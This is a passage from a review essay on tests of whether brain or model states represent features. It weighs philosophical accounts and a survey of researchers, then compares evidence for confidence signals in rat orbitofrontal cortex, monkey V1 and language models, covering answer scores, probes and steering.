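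Information theory can't supply this idea of a mistake. The forum post *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* argues that an account based on mutual information has to explain how a physical state could be wrong by its own standards, not just by an outside interpreter's. For example, response B is high for a few unripe apples. We could say that B is wrong about them, or that it correctly represents a strange category of exactly the apples for which it is high. The mutual information between B and ripeness is the same under both interpretations.

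The way the system uses B gives a reason to prefer the first reading. When B is high for an unripe apple, the participant eats it as if it were ripe, and it tastes sour.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, drops misrepresentation as a requirement and proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for representation. The state must carry information about the feature, and the system must be able to exploit that information. Exploiting it must enable robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in the circumstances. The state must also help cause that behaviour.

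Yetman explains these conditions with a map of Toronto. Someone who uses the map only to soak up spilled milk isn't exploiting what it shows about the streets. The map also carries information about which inks the printer had, but it doesn't represent the inks to a driver whose behaviour has nothing to do with them. These conditions are close to the requirement that an intervention should change behaviour in a way that fits the feature.

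Robustness adds to the four tests because it is meant to exclude a look-up table, a stored list that pairs each input with an output. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12, whereas a system that represents numbers and can multiply them may find one. Yetman's main evidence that language models don't always work from such a table is their success on unfamiliar inputs. Tests of representation should therefore include inputs unlike the ones the system learned from.

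Yetman objects that Harding's third criterion assumes that correct representations explain success and incorrect ones explain failure. A driver who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost, while a driver whose map is right only about the highways will do fine by staying on them.

An example from Pohl and colleagues helps to assess this objection. A person sees a line tilted 30° to the right of vertical and reports 25°. The brain may have represented the tilt as 25°, or it may have represented it correctly and a later process may have interfered. A third case, which supports Yetman, reverses the second:

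| True tilt | Tilt that the state stands for | Reported tilt | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 25° | 25° | The state is wrong, and the report follows it |
| 30° | 30° | 25° | The state is right, and a later process adds an error |
| 30° | 25° | 30° | The state is wrong, and a later process corrects it |

Wrong states and wrong reports can thus occur separately, so Yetman is right that misrepresentation alone doesn't explain failure. But Harding's criterion requires only that a state could be wrong, and the third case makes sense only if it could. The example of the map that is accurate only about highways also depends on the possibility of error, since the map misrepresents most of the city. Yetman's examples weaken one reason for the criterion but don't refute the criterion itself.

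A researcher can try to tell the first two cases apart by fitting a model of the neural code on other trials and applying it to the trials with errors. If the tilt the model recovers is closer to the reported tilt than to the true one, the state was probably wrong. This works only if the brain decodes the state roughly as the model does. Error trials are valuable whether or not misrepresentation is a condition of representation, because they are the only trials on which the true and reported tilts differ.

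Harding and Yetman also disagree about whether a state represents a feature only relative to a particular task. Harding holds that it does. Yetman replies that a claim tied to one task explains too little, since a map of Toronto helps its owner get between any two points in the city, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. Harding's version suits the result of a single experiment, because an experiment always concerns some task. Researchers usually hope to establish the broader claim that Yetman describes, and they can support it by showing that the same state guides behaviour across several tasks.

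### Standards for belief in language models

It is harder to show that a system has a belief than to show that it represents tilt. Herrmann and Levinstein, who showed that early truth probes failed on negated sentences, propose four standards for treating a state in a language model as a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

| Standard | Requirement | Closest of the four tests | What it adds |
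|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The decoded beliefs are mostly true where the model should know the answer | Sensitivity | The researcher must choose questions with settled answers |
| Coherence | The beliefs are logically consistent and survive rephrasing | Invariance, for rephrasing | Logical relations between different sentences |
| Uniformity | The same decoding method works across subjects | Invariance to topic | The method must be one that researchers can apply to new subjects |
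| Use | The model draws on the beliefs to decide what to write | Functionality | The effect must be one that a belief would have |

Coherence is the largest addition. Suppose that a probe gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9 and "Paris is not in France" a probability of 0.6. These should add up to 1, so the probe can't be reading a coherent belief about where Paris is. Coherence also requires that if "Proust was French" has a probability of 0.7, "Paris is in France and Proust was French" has a probability no higher than 0.7.

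Researchers can test coherence without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a model's probabilities for the two should still add up to 1. Researchers can't measure accuracy on such questions, or on disputed ones in economics or philosophy. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring beliefs to be reasonable instead of true, since a model trained on falsehoods might have good grounds for false beliefs. They chose truth because it is much easier to check and better explains why a model performs well.

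None of the four standards corresponds directly to conditional specificity, although Herrmann and Levinstein describe the problem it addresses. Settled facts tend to be easy to verify online, accepted by scientists and believed by most people in the West. A probe could detect any of these properties instead of truth and still be accurate. Coherence doesn't rule them all out either, because the claims true in some imagined world are as logically consistent as the claims true in this one. To separate truth from popular belief, a researcher would need statements on which the two differ, such as common misconceptions.

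Their example of use goes further than most experiments on truth probes. In it, a model has learned that umbrellas keep people dry, and a user going out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The researcher pushes the model's activations for the fact about umbrellas towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that fact. A preference for the word "True" would not easily explain this result, but it remained a possible explanation in the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues.

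Herrmann and Levinstein consider Harding's misrepresentation criterion redundant for beliefs, because any state that marks sentences as true or false could mark one wrongly. Yetman thinks Herrmann and Levinstein's standards describe one kind of representation, not representation in general. This seems right for coherence and uniformity. A neuron can represent the tilt of a line without representing any logical combinations that would need to be consistent, and Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. A model could track truth in a different way for every subject, but researchers would then have trouble finding out what it believes.

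### Do researchers agree on what the word means?

All these proposals depend on researchers having a reasonably definite idea of representation that can be made precise. In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) used a survey to test how researchers apply the word. They sent 14,338 recruitment emails and advertised online, and 736 people completed the survey. After exclusions, they analysed the answers of neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers.

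Participants read about brain activity recorded while people looked at pictures, mostly of faces. They then rated six descriptions on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). The descriptions were that the activity represented the stimuli, carried information about them, was about them, responded to them, processed them or identified them. Three of the four studies gave different participants different versions of the story:

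| Study | What the story varied or described | Result for "represents" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The recording came from a single neuron or from a whole brain area | No sign that it mattered |
| 2 | The area responded only to faces, or to houses as well | Psychologists agreed more when it responded only to faces; the difference for neuroscientists was small and not significant (p = 0.059) |
| 3 | The area's activity merely correlated with faces, or the area was also part of a larger network | No sign that it mattered |
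| 4 | The face area responded once to a house | Neuroscientists and psychologists tended to reject calling this a misrepresentation |

An overwhelming majority of respondents agreed that cognition involves representations. But when neuroscientists and psychologists were asked whether particular activity represented a stimulus, their average answer in the first study was "neither agree nor disagree". Individual answers clustered around the middle, so the average was not the result of two opposing camps cancelling out. The neuroscientists and psychologists were much more willing to say that the activity responded to the stimulus, processed it or carried information about it.

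Favela and Machery concluded that the concept of representation is imprecise and that researchers should either reform it or eliminate it. In their later *Precis* of the paper, they call the concept "unclear" and also "confused", because participants didn't seem to distinguish representations from natural signs. They also doubt that either reform or elimination will succeed, and they add the option of living with the imprecision, as biologists have done with the concept of a gene.

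In a *Commentary*, Richmond (2023) accepts the results but not the conclusion, which depends on the assumption that concepts are for sorting things into categories. Some scientists model traffic as a fluid because the mathematics of fluids helps them predict it, even though they don't think traffic is a fluid. A survey that asked them whether it is one would miss this use of the concept. On this view, a survey should find out what researchers can do with the concept of representation, such as which predictions it helps them make.

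A reader of the *Precis* suggested that the result of the fourth study may have another explanation: scientists may want to know much more about what a brain area does before they say it has made a mistake. Favela and Machery conceded that their data can't rule this out. The same caution could also explain the neutral answers in the other studies. A short description of an area that responds to faces and not houses provides evidence of sensitivity, but it doesn't rule out most confounds or report an intervention, so "neither agree nor disagree" is a sensible answer by the standards of the four tests.

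Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, argue that researchers have to tolerate the ambiguity for now. The concept is meant to help explain how nervous systems produce abilities such as perception and memory, and nobody yet knows what form those explanations will take. They might involve single neurons, whole networks or changes over time, so a strict definition could rule out the right explanation in advance. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa do object to uses of the word that serve only professional gain.

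Their example is the retina. Pressing on a closed eye makes people see spots of light, because retinal neurons respond to pressure as well as to light. Scientists nevertheless say that these neurons represent light, since only the response to light is connected to the function of vision. The four tests can explain much of this choice. The neurons are sensitive to both light and pressure, but later processing treats their activity as information about light, which is why people see spots. The spots are also a misrepresentation, since there is no light where they appear.

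One reader objected that scientists will not know when they have reached a goal this unspecified. The reader also argued that meaning is not a physical property, so no number of correlations could establish what brain activity is about. If that is right, the four tests can't establish meaning either. They can still establish what information a state carries and what the system does with it, and neuroscientists in the survey were comfortable with such descriptions.

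Pohl and colleagues are more optimistic. They cite the survey as evidence of uncertainty but believe that neuroscientists implicitly agree on what characterizes representation, because mature lines of research end up addressing the same four questions. The two positions are partly compatible, since researchers can agree that invariance matters to whether the parietal cortex represents number and still be unsure how much invariance is enough.

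The third study is harder to reconcile with implicit agreement. If researchers agree that a representation has to be used, learning that an area belongs to a larger network should have made them more willing to apply the word. However, nothing in the story showed that altering the area changed anything, and the study may have missed an effect on their willingness. A better study would give researchers the results of all four tests for an imaginary brain area, change one result at a time, and measure which changes affect their judgement.

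## Confidence in animals and language models, taken through all four tests

Confidence is a good feature on which to try all four tests because researchers have looked for it in rats, monkeys and language models, testing some of the same predictions. Decision confidence is the probability that one's own choice is correct, given the evidence used to make it. It differs from uncertainty about the stimulus. For example, a hiker may be unsure how steep a slope is but quite sure that it is too steep to cross.

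### What confidence should look like

In the usual model of a two-way choice, a stimulus carries evidence of strength Δ for one option, and the system gets a noisy reading of it:

d = Δ + noise

The sign of d determines the choice. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and nothing favours either option beforehand, then confidence is

C = Φ(|d| / σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its mean. Suppose a rat has to decide whether a mixture contains more of odour A or odour B, and its noise is 10 percentage points. If the mixture smells to the rat like 60% A, it should choose A with 84% confidence. If it smells like 70% A, the confidence should be 98%.

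The same mixture gives different readings on different trials, and this affects correct choices and errors in opposite ways. With σ set to 1, the model predicts:

| Strength of evidence (Δ) | Correct choices | Average size of d when correct | Average size of d when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

When the evidence is strong, an error occurs only if noise pushes the reading across the boundary, and the noise rarely pushes it far past. Mistakes on easy trials should therefore come with low confidence. As the evidence gets stronger, confidence should rise on correct trials and fall on errors. A signal that followed only the difficulty of the stimulus would not show this pattern, because it would be the same for right and wrong choices about the same stimulus.

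### Rats that wait for water

Rats can't rate their confidence, so experimenters need a behavioural proxy. *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence* (Lak, Costa and colleagues, 2014) used how long rats were willing to wait for a reward. Ten rats sniffed a mixture of two odours and went to a port on the left or right, depending on which odour was stronger. After a correct choice, water arrived following a random delay of 0.5 to 8 seconds. After a wrong choice nothing happened, so the rat had to decide when to give up. The researchers also withheld the water on 10–15% of correct trials to measure how long the rats would wait when no reward interrupted them.

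An ideal rat gives up when the chance of water in the next moment falls below what it could earn by starting a new trial. Leaving aside the fixed half-second at the start, this gives

waiting time = τ × ln( C/(1 − C) × (1 − κτ)/(κτ) )

Here τ is the time constant of the delays, 1.5 seconds, and κ is the average number of rewards per second. If κτ is 0.2, the rat should wait 2.7 seconds at 60% confidence and 5.4 seconds at 90%.

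The rats' behavior fitted the model well. Among choices of the same intermediate difficulty, those followed by longer waits were more often correct. With stronger evidence, the rats waited longer after correct choices and gave up sooner after errors. Other factors also affected waiting. For example, seven of the ten rats waited significantly longer if their previous choice had been correct, but this did not noticeably change how waiting depended on confidence.

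Masset, Ott and colleagues (2020), in *Behavior- And Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, looked for a representation of confidence in single neurons of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps to evaluate expected outcomes. The study used waiting time as a proxy for confidence, and Walker and colleagues list it as passing all four of their criteria.

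The neurons were sensitive to confidence, since their activity tracked it as the statistical model defines it. They also showed conditional specificity with respect to the features of the input, because their activity still varied with confidence when the odour mixture was fixed. A neuron whose activity depended only on how evenly the two odours were mixed would respond the same way to correct and wrong choices about the same mixture.

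For invariance, Masset and colleagues had rats make some choices by smell and others by hearing, and found that single neurons encoded confidence in both. A response to some property of odours could not explain the encoding of confidence in choices made by hearing. Christensen, Ott and colleagues similarly report that orbitofrontal neurons that encoded confidence remained stable while rats learned to judge new stimuli.

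The evidence that rats use this signal is that the neurons' activity predicted both how long a rat would wait on the current trial and how it would change its strategy for later choices. Confidence should matter for learning because a reward is more informative after a choice the rat was unsure about. If a rat is 55% confident, one drop of water exceeds its expectation by 0.45 drops, but if it is 95% confident, the surplus is only 0.05. Rats do seem to learn in this way (Lak, Hueske and colleagues, 2020, *Reinforcement biases subsequent perceptual decisions when confidence is low*).

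Predicting two behaviours is better evidence than predicting one. A neuron that only signalled an urge to leave the port might predict the wait, but we would have no obvious reason to expect it to predict a choice on a later trial. But both links are correlations, and an unused copy of the confidence signal would also predict both behaviours.

### Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex

In the 2014 study, Lak and colleagues had already intervened on the region by injecting muscimol into the orbitofrontal cortex of four rats on alternate testing days. They compared the rats' behaviour on those days with their behaviour on days when they received salt water or nothing.

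On the drug, the rats judged the odours as accurately as before, and their average wait did not change detectably. But they now waited less after correct choices and longer after errors, so a long wait became a much poorer sign that the rat had chosen correctly.

This makes several simpler explanations unlikely. Impatience, or a weaker desire for water, should have shortened all waits. A poor sense of time should have affected waits after correct and wrong choices alike. An earlier experiment on monkeys was harder to interpret. Silencing the pulvinar, a structure deep in the brain, made the monkeys opt out of a wager more often without affecting their judgements, but Lak and colleagues point out that lower attention or less willingness to take risks could have had the same effect.

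Five more rats served as a control because the tubes that delivered the drug had missed their target. In three, the tubes were too far to the side, and the drug affected neither their choices nor their waiting pattern. In the other two, the tubes had also reached the piriform cortex, which processes smells, and these rats became worse at judging the odours. So the drug could impair choices if it reached the right tissue, which makes the main group's unchanged accuracy more convincing than it would be with four rats alone.

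Expected reward is the one remaining rival feature. Every correct choice in this task earned the same drop of water, so a more confident rat could also expect more water. Varying the size of the drop would separate confidence from expected reward. Lak and colleagues consider their results compatible with a general role for the region in predicting outcomes, with confidence as one component.

The drug also silenced every neuron it reached, not just those that encode confidence. A more specific experiment would activate the high-confidence neurons after a wrong choice. If they represent confidence, the rat should wait longer for water and learn less from it if it arrives.

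The inactivation also doesn't show where the brain computes confidence. Lak and colleagues think that areas involved in the choice probably compute it and pass it on. Recordings from monkeys are consistent with this. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, found that neurons in LIP carry information about whether a choice is correct shortly before the monkey reports it. These neurons are among those whose activity builds up towards the choice.

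### Choices that depend on uncertainty

An experiment on the visual cortex of monkeys came closer to testing specificity and use together. Edgar Walker, James Cotton and colleagues published it in 2020 as *A neural basis of probabilistic computation in visual cortex*, and Walker and colleagues cite it as an example of the code-driven approach. The experiment concerns uncertainty about a stimulus's orientation, one of the things decision confidence depends on.

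The monkeys sorted stimuli into categories in a task where the best answer depended on how uncertain they were. In a made-up example, suppose that lines in a "narrow" category are spread around vertical with a standard deviation of 3°, and lines in a "wide" category with a standard deviation of 15°. A monkey sees a line that looks tilted by 10°. If its perception has an error of only 2°, it should answer "wide" for any apparent tilt above 6.3°, including this one. If the error is 10°, the boundary moves out to 13.4°, so the better answer for the same apparent tilt is "narrow".

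The researchers recorded from groups of neurons in V1 and calculated the uncertainty on each trial from this activity. Their method was similar to the one Geurts and colleagues used with fMRI, except that they trained an artificial neural network to model the neural code. The calculated uncertainty varied with the contrast of the image, as it should.

The important test used trials with the same stimulus. Neural activity still varied between them, and the uncertainty read from it helped to account for the monkey's choices. In an experiment on people, also with the input fixed, uncertainty read from fMRI activity in the visual cortex predicted how much their reports of orientation varied.

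Such a result bears on both specificity and use, because it rules out stimulus features as confounds and links the signal to behaviour. But a lapse of attention could still explain the link, and nobody altered the uncertainty signal to see whether the choices would change.

Researchers can't run this test with a proxy taken from the stimulus, because the proxy doesn't vary when the stimulus is fixed. Walker and colleagues describe a substitute from McGuire and colleagues, who found brain activity that followed an ideal observer's uncertainty, removed everything the ideal observer predicted, and showed that the remainder still correlated with behaviour.

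### Four signatures in a model's answer scores

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, tested the predictions about correct and wrong choices on language models that accept images. In the main task, Qwen 2.5 7B was given two patches of visual noise and indicated which had the higher contrast by answering with one of two letters. The internal state they examined was the logit difference, the score for one answer minus the score for the other. Its sign shows which answer the model favours and its size shows how strongly.

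Because the model has no random noise, Kumaran and colleagues relied on variation between images. They generated many pairs of patches with the same difference in contrast but different random grain, much as experimenters redraw the moving dots on each trial for a monkey. They also swapped which letter stood for which side on half the trials, so that a preference for a letter would not look like a preference for a patch.

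They looked for four signatures of decision confidence, from the weakest to the strictest:

1. The model chooses an answer more often as the evidence for it grows.
2. The logit difference rises steadily with the evidence, and changes sign when the evidence does.
3. Among images of equal difficulty, a larger logit difference goes with a greater chance of being correct.
4. As the evidence gets stronger, the size of the logit difference rises on correct trials and falls on errors.

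The first two show only that the scores follow the evidence, which is sensitivity. The third tests conditional specificity, with difficulty as the rival feature. The fourth is the pattern derived at the start of this section.

Qwen showed all four signatures on the contrast task. For the third, Kumaran and colleagues sorted 48,000 trials into four levels of difficulty and fitted a regression that predicted correctness from difficulty level and the size of the logit difference. The coefficient for the logit difference was 4.12, so an increase of one unit on the regression's scale multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 62. For the fourth, the slope relating the logit difference to the difference in contrast was +8.08 on correct trials and −1.11 on errors, so a 0.1 larger difference in contrast went with a logit difference about 0.81 larger on correct trials and 0.11 smaller on errors.

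Images within each of the four difficulty levels still differ in difficulty, so a signal that tracked difficulty alone could predict correctness slightly even within a level. These differences are unlikely to explain the result, because adding the logit difference to the strength of the evidence raised the AUROC for predicting correctness from 0.864 to 0.926.

A fixed preference for one answer is a rival explanation for the third and fourth signatures. Suppose a noiseless system's logit difference is always Δ − 0.08. When Δ is 0.05, it answers wrongly and the difference has size 0.03. When Δ is −0.05, it answers correctly and the size is 0.13. So at equal difficulty, larger differences go with correct answers. The size on error trials also shrinks to 0 as Δ rises to 0.08, while the size on correct trials rises over the full range of stimuli. The system therefore shows both signatures, although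 its evidence never varies between images with the same Δ.

Qwen did have such a preference, but it was small in the contrast task. It shifted the boundary by 0.019, whereas moving Qwen's choices from 25% to 75% in favour of one side took a change of 0.088. In a second task, judging which of two circles was larger, the preference shifted the boundary by 0.080 and the corresponding change was 0.090, so the preference could account for much more there. Kumaran and colleagues addressed this problem in the size task for another model, Gemma 3 12B, by measuring difficulty and correctness from the model's own boundary. Gemma's logit difference still predicted correctness.

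The signatures also appeared when the models judged whether a shape was round or angular, or which of two cities had more people. The city task is a harder case because the experimenters don't know what the model remembers about each city. Qwen was right on only 61.8% of 50,000 pairs, but its logit difference still rose with the evidence on correct trials (+0.304) and fell on errors (−0.145). Across all the simple tasks of this kind, the only exception was Gemma 3 on the contrast task, where the slope on errors was flat.

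### Withholding doubtful answers

Kumaran and colleagues then tested whether Qwen's confidence was related to a later decision. They showed Qwen the image, the question and its own answer again, and told it to withhold the answer unless it had at least a 60% chance of being right. Qwen withheld 87.7% of its answers. The answers it gave were right 99.95% of the time, compared with 92.2% for all its answers.

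The logit difference predicted these decisions better than the strength of the evidence (AUROC 0.840 against 0.796). Qwen's decisions also agreed on 91.6% of trials with a simple rule that withheld the answers with the smallest logit differences. Two unrelated rules that each withheld 87.7% of answers would agree on 78% of trials, so the agreement is above chance, but by less than the 91.6% figure suggests.

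Qwen chose well which answers to keep, but it followed the 60% rule poorly. The answers it withheld were right 91.2% of the time, so a model that had accurate probabilities and followed the instruction would have kept most of them. Its choices are evidence that Qwen can rank its answers by how likely they are to be right, but not that it has accurate probabilities for them.

### Where the full pattern disappears

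In a harder test, Qwen and Google's Gemini Flash 3 answered questions about computer-generated scenes, such as whether a scene contained equal numbers of two kinds of object. Kumaran and colleagues blurred the images to make the questions harder. The logit difference still helped to predict correctness after they accounted for blur, and for features such as crowding in the analyses where they could estimate this. On correct trials, the difference was larger for clearer images. On errors, it stayed roughly flat as the images got clearer in three of the four combinations of model and task, and rose in the fourth.

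Kumaran and colleagues don't count this against their hypothesis. More contrast on the right is evidence for "right", but a sharper image is not evidence for either "yes" or "no". They argue that without a model of how blur affects the evidence for each answer, nobody can say which pattern confidence should produce. The argument is reasonable, but it means that no result for the strictest signature can currently count against the hypothesis on complex questions, the kind people mostly ask chatbots. The secure result for these questions is that the scores carry some information about correctness beyond the measured difficulty.

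### Why the answer scores are not enough

The model normally gives the answer with the highest score, so changing the sign of the logit difference changes the answer by construction. This doesn't show whether anything uses the size of the difference. The abstention test gives only correlational evidence on that point, because Qwen was given the image again and could have assessed it afresh.

The signatures also don't show whether a signal tracks the probability of being correct or only the strength of the evidence. In the odour example, a reading 10 points from the boundary should give 84% confidence if the noise is 10 points, but only 69% if it is 20. A signal that tracked only the distance would be the same in both cases, yet it would show all four signatures at either noise level. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to vary the reliability of the evidence separately from its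 strength, which Kumaran and colleagues did not do.

Most importantly, the scores come at the end of the computation. A claim that a model represents confidence internally is about earlier activations, which may differ from the scores. Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026), in *Unsure but Certain*, found such a difference in diffusion language models, which fill in a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it token by token. Swapping letters in arithmetic problems lowered the accuracy of one such model, LLaDA 8B, from 56.0% to 37.3%, while its average confidence in its answers fell only from 0.988 to 0.982.

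The confidence scores also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with the AUROC falling from 0.666 to 0.575. A linear probe on the activations for the answer reached 0.665 on the same garbled problems, so the activations carried information about correctness that the reported confidence mostly didn't reflect. The probe's advantage over the reported confidence was modest and varied between sets of typing errors. The probe did better for three of the four sets on these problems, and for all four on science questions.

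### Steering and erasing confidence inside a model

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) intervened on the activations of language models. They gave 11 models questions from TruthfulQA, which people and models often answer with popular misconceptions. Each question came with a correct or an incorrect answer, and the researchers trained linear probes to tell the two apart. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97. A probe given only the answer's length reached 0.54, and the main probe still worked on rephrased answers, so neither length nor exact wording explains its success.

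To test whether Qwen2-7B uses the probe's direction, they added it to the model's activations while the model wrote its own answers to new questions. The strongest push towards "correct" lowered the error rate from 56% to 52%, and the strongest push away from it raised the rate to 61%, a total swing of 9.1 percentage points. Random directions changed the error rate by 0.8 points, and directions at right angles to the probe's changed it by 0.3. Five other models showed the same pattern.

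These controls show that the effect depends on the direction and not just on the disturbance. They don't include the stricter null of scrambled labels.

Cho and colleagues also erased the direction, after which probes could no longer tell correct answers from incorrect ones in any of the five models tested. They describe the direction as necessary for detection, which is true of detection by a probe, but the result shows only that the erasure was complete. To find out whether a model needs the direction, researchers would have to erase it and then check the model's own answers. A third method swapped a few dimensions of the activations between correct and incorrect examples. It located the effect in at most five dimensions, but this was again an effect on predicted correctness, not on the model's own answers.

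There is also some doubt about which feature the direction represents. Raising a person's confidence should make them bet more and hesitate less, but it shouldn't make them right more often. A push that reduces errors seems more likely to be changing which statements the model treats as true. But in the experiment by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues described at the start of the report, steering shifted how often Gemma 3 27B abstained in the way a change in confidence should. That is better evidence of a functional confidence signal, although the confident and unconfident trials used to find the steering direction may have differed in other ways, such as question difficulty.

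The directions found by Cho and colleagues did poorly on invariance. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had an average AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other sets of questions. Training on several sets together raised this to 0.73–0.91 in the larger models, all of which were also instruction-tuned. On a fourth set, the TruthfulQA probes did worse than chance. Probes trained on that set reached 0.99, so the information was present, but in a direction almost at right angles to the TruthfulQA direction.

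### A scorecard

The columns below concern different features, so they can't be used to rank the systems. In the rat column, the recordings come from single neurons, but the inactivation was of a whole region in other animals, so it didn't directly test the recorded neurons. The last column combines directions from different models, and no single direction in it has passed all four tests.

| Test | Rat orbitofrontal cortex: decision confidence | Monkey V1: uncertainty about orientation | Answer scores of models that accept images: decision confidence | Directions inside language models: correctness or confidence |
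|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Passed. Single neurons follow confidence (Masset and colleagues). | Passed. The uncertainty read from neurons varies with contrast (Walker and colleagues). | Passed. Larger logit differences go with correct answers (Kumaran and colleagues). | Passed. Probes separate correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97 (Cho and colleagues). |
| Conditional specificity | Passed for features of the input. Expected reward remains a rival in the waiting task. | Passed for every feature of the image, since the link to choices survives when the image is fixed. Attention remains a rival. | Passed for difficulty, with a coefficient of 4.12 in Qwen. A fixed preference for one answer may contribute in some tasks. | Partly passed. Length and exact wording don't explain the probes' success, but other rivals remain. |
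| Invariance | Passed for smell and hearing. The neurons also stay stable while rats learn new stimuli (Christensen and colleagues). | Not established. Code-driven studies rarely test it. | Partly passed. The pattern recurs for contrast, size, shape and cities, but not in full for complex scenes. | Mostly failed for probes trained on one set of questions. Training on several sets helps. |
| Functionality | Supported by intervention. Silencing the region weakens the link between waiting and confidence but leaves choices intact (Lak and colleagues). | Supported by correlation. The uncertainty predicts choices with the image fixed. | Built in for the choice itself. Supported by correlation for withholding answers. | Supported by intervention. Steering changes error rates in six models and abstention in Gemma 3 27B. Erasure has not yet shown that the models need the direction. |
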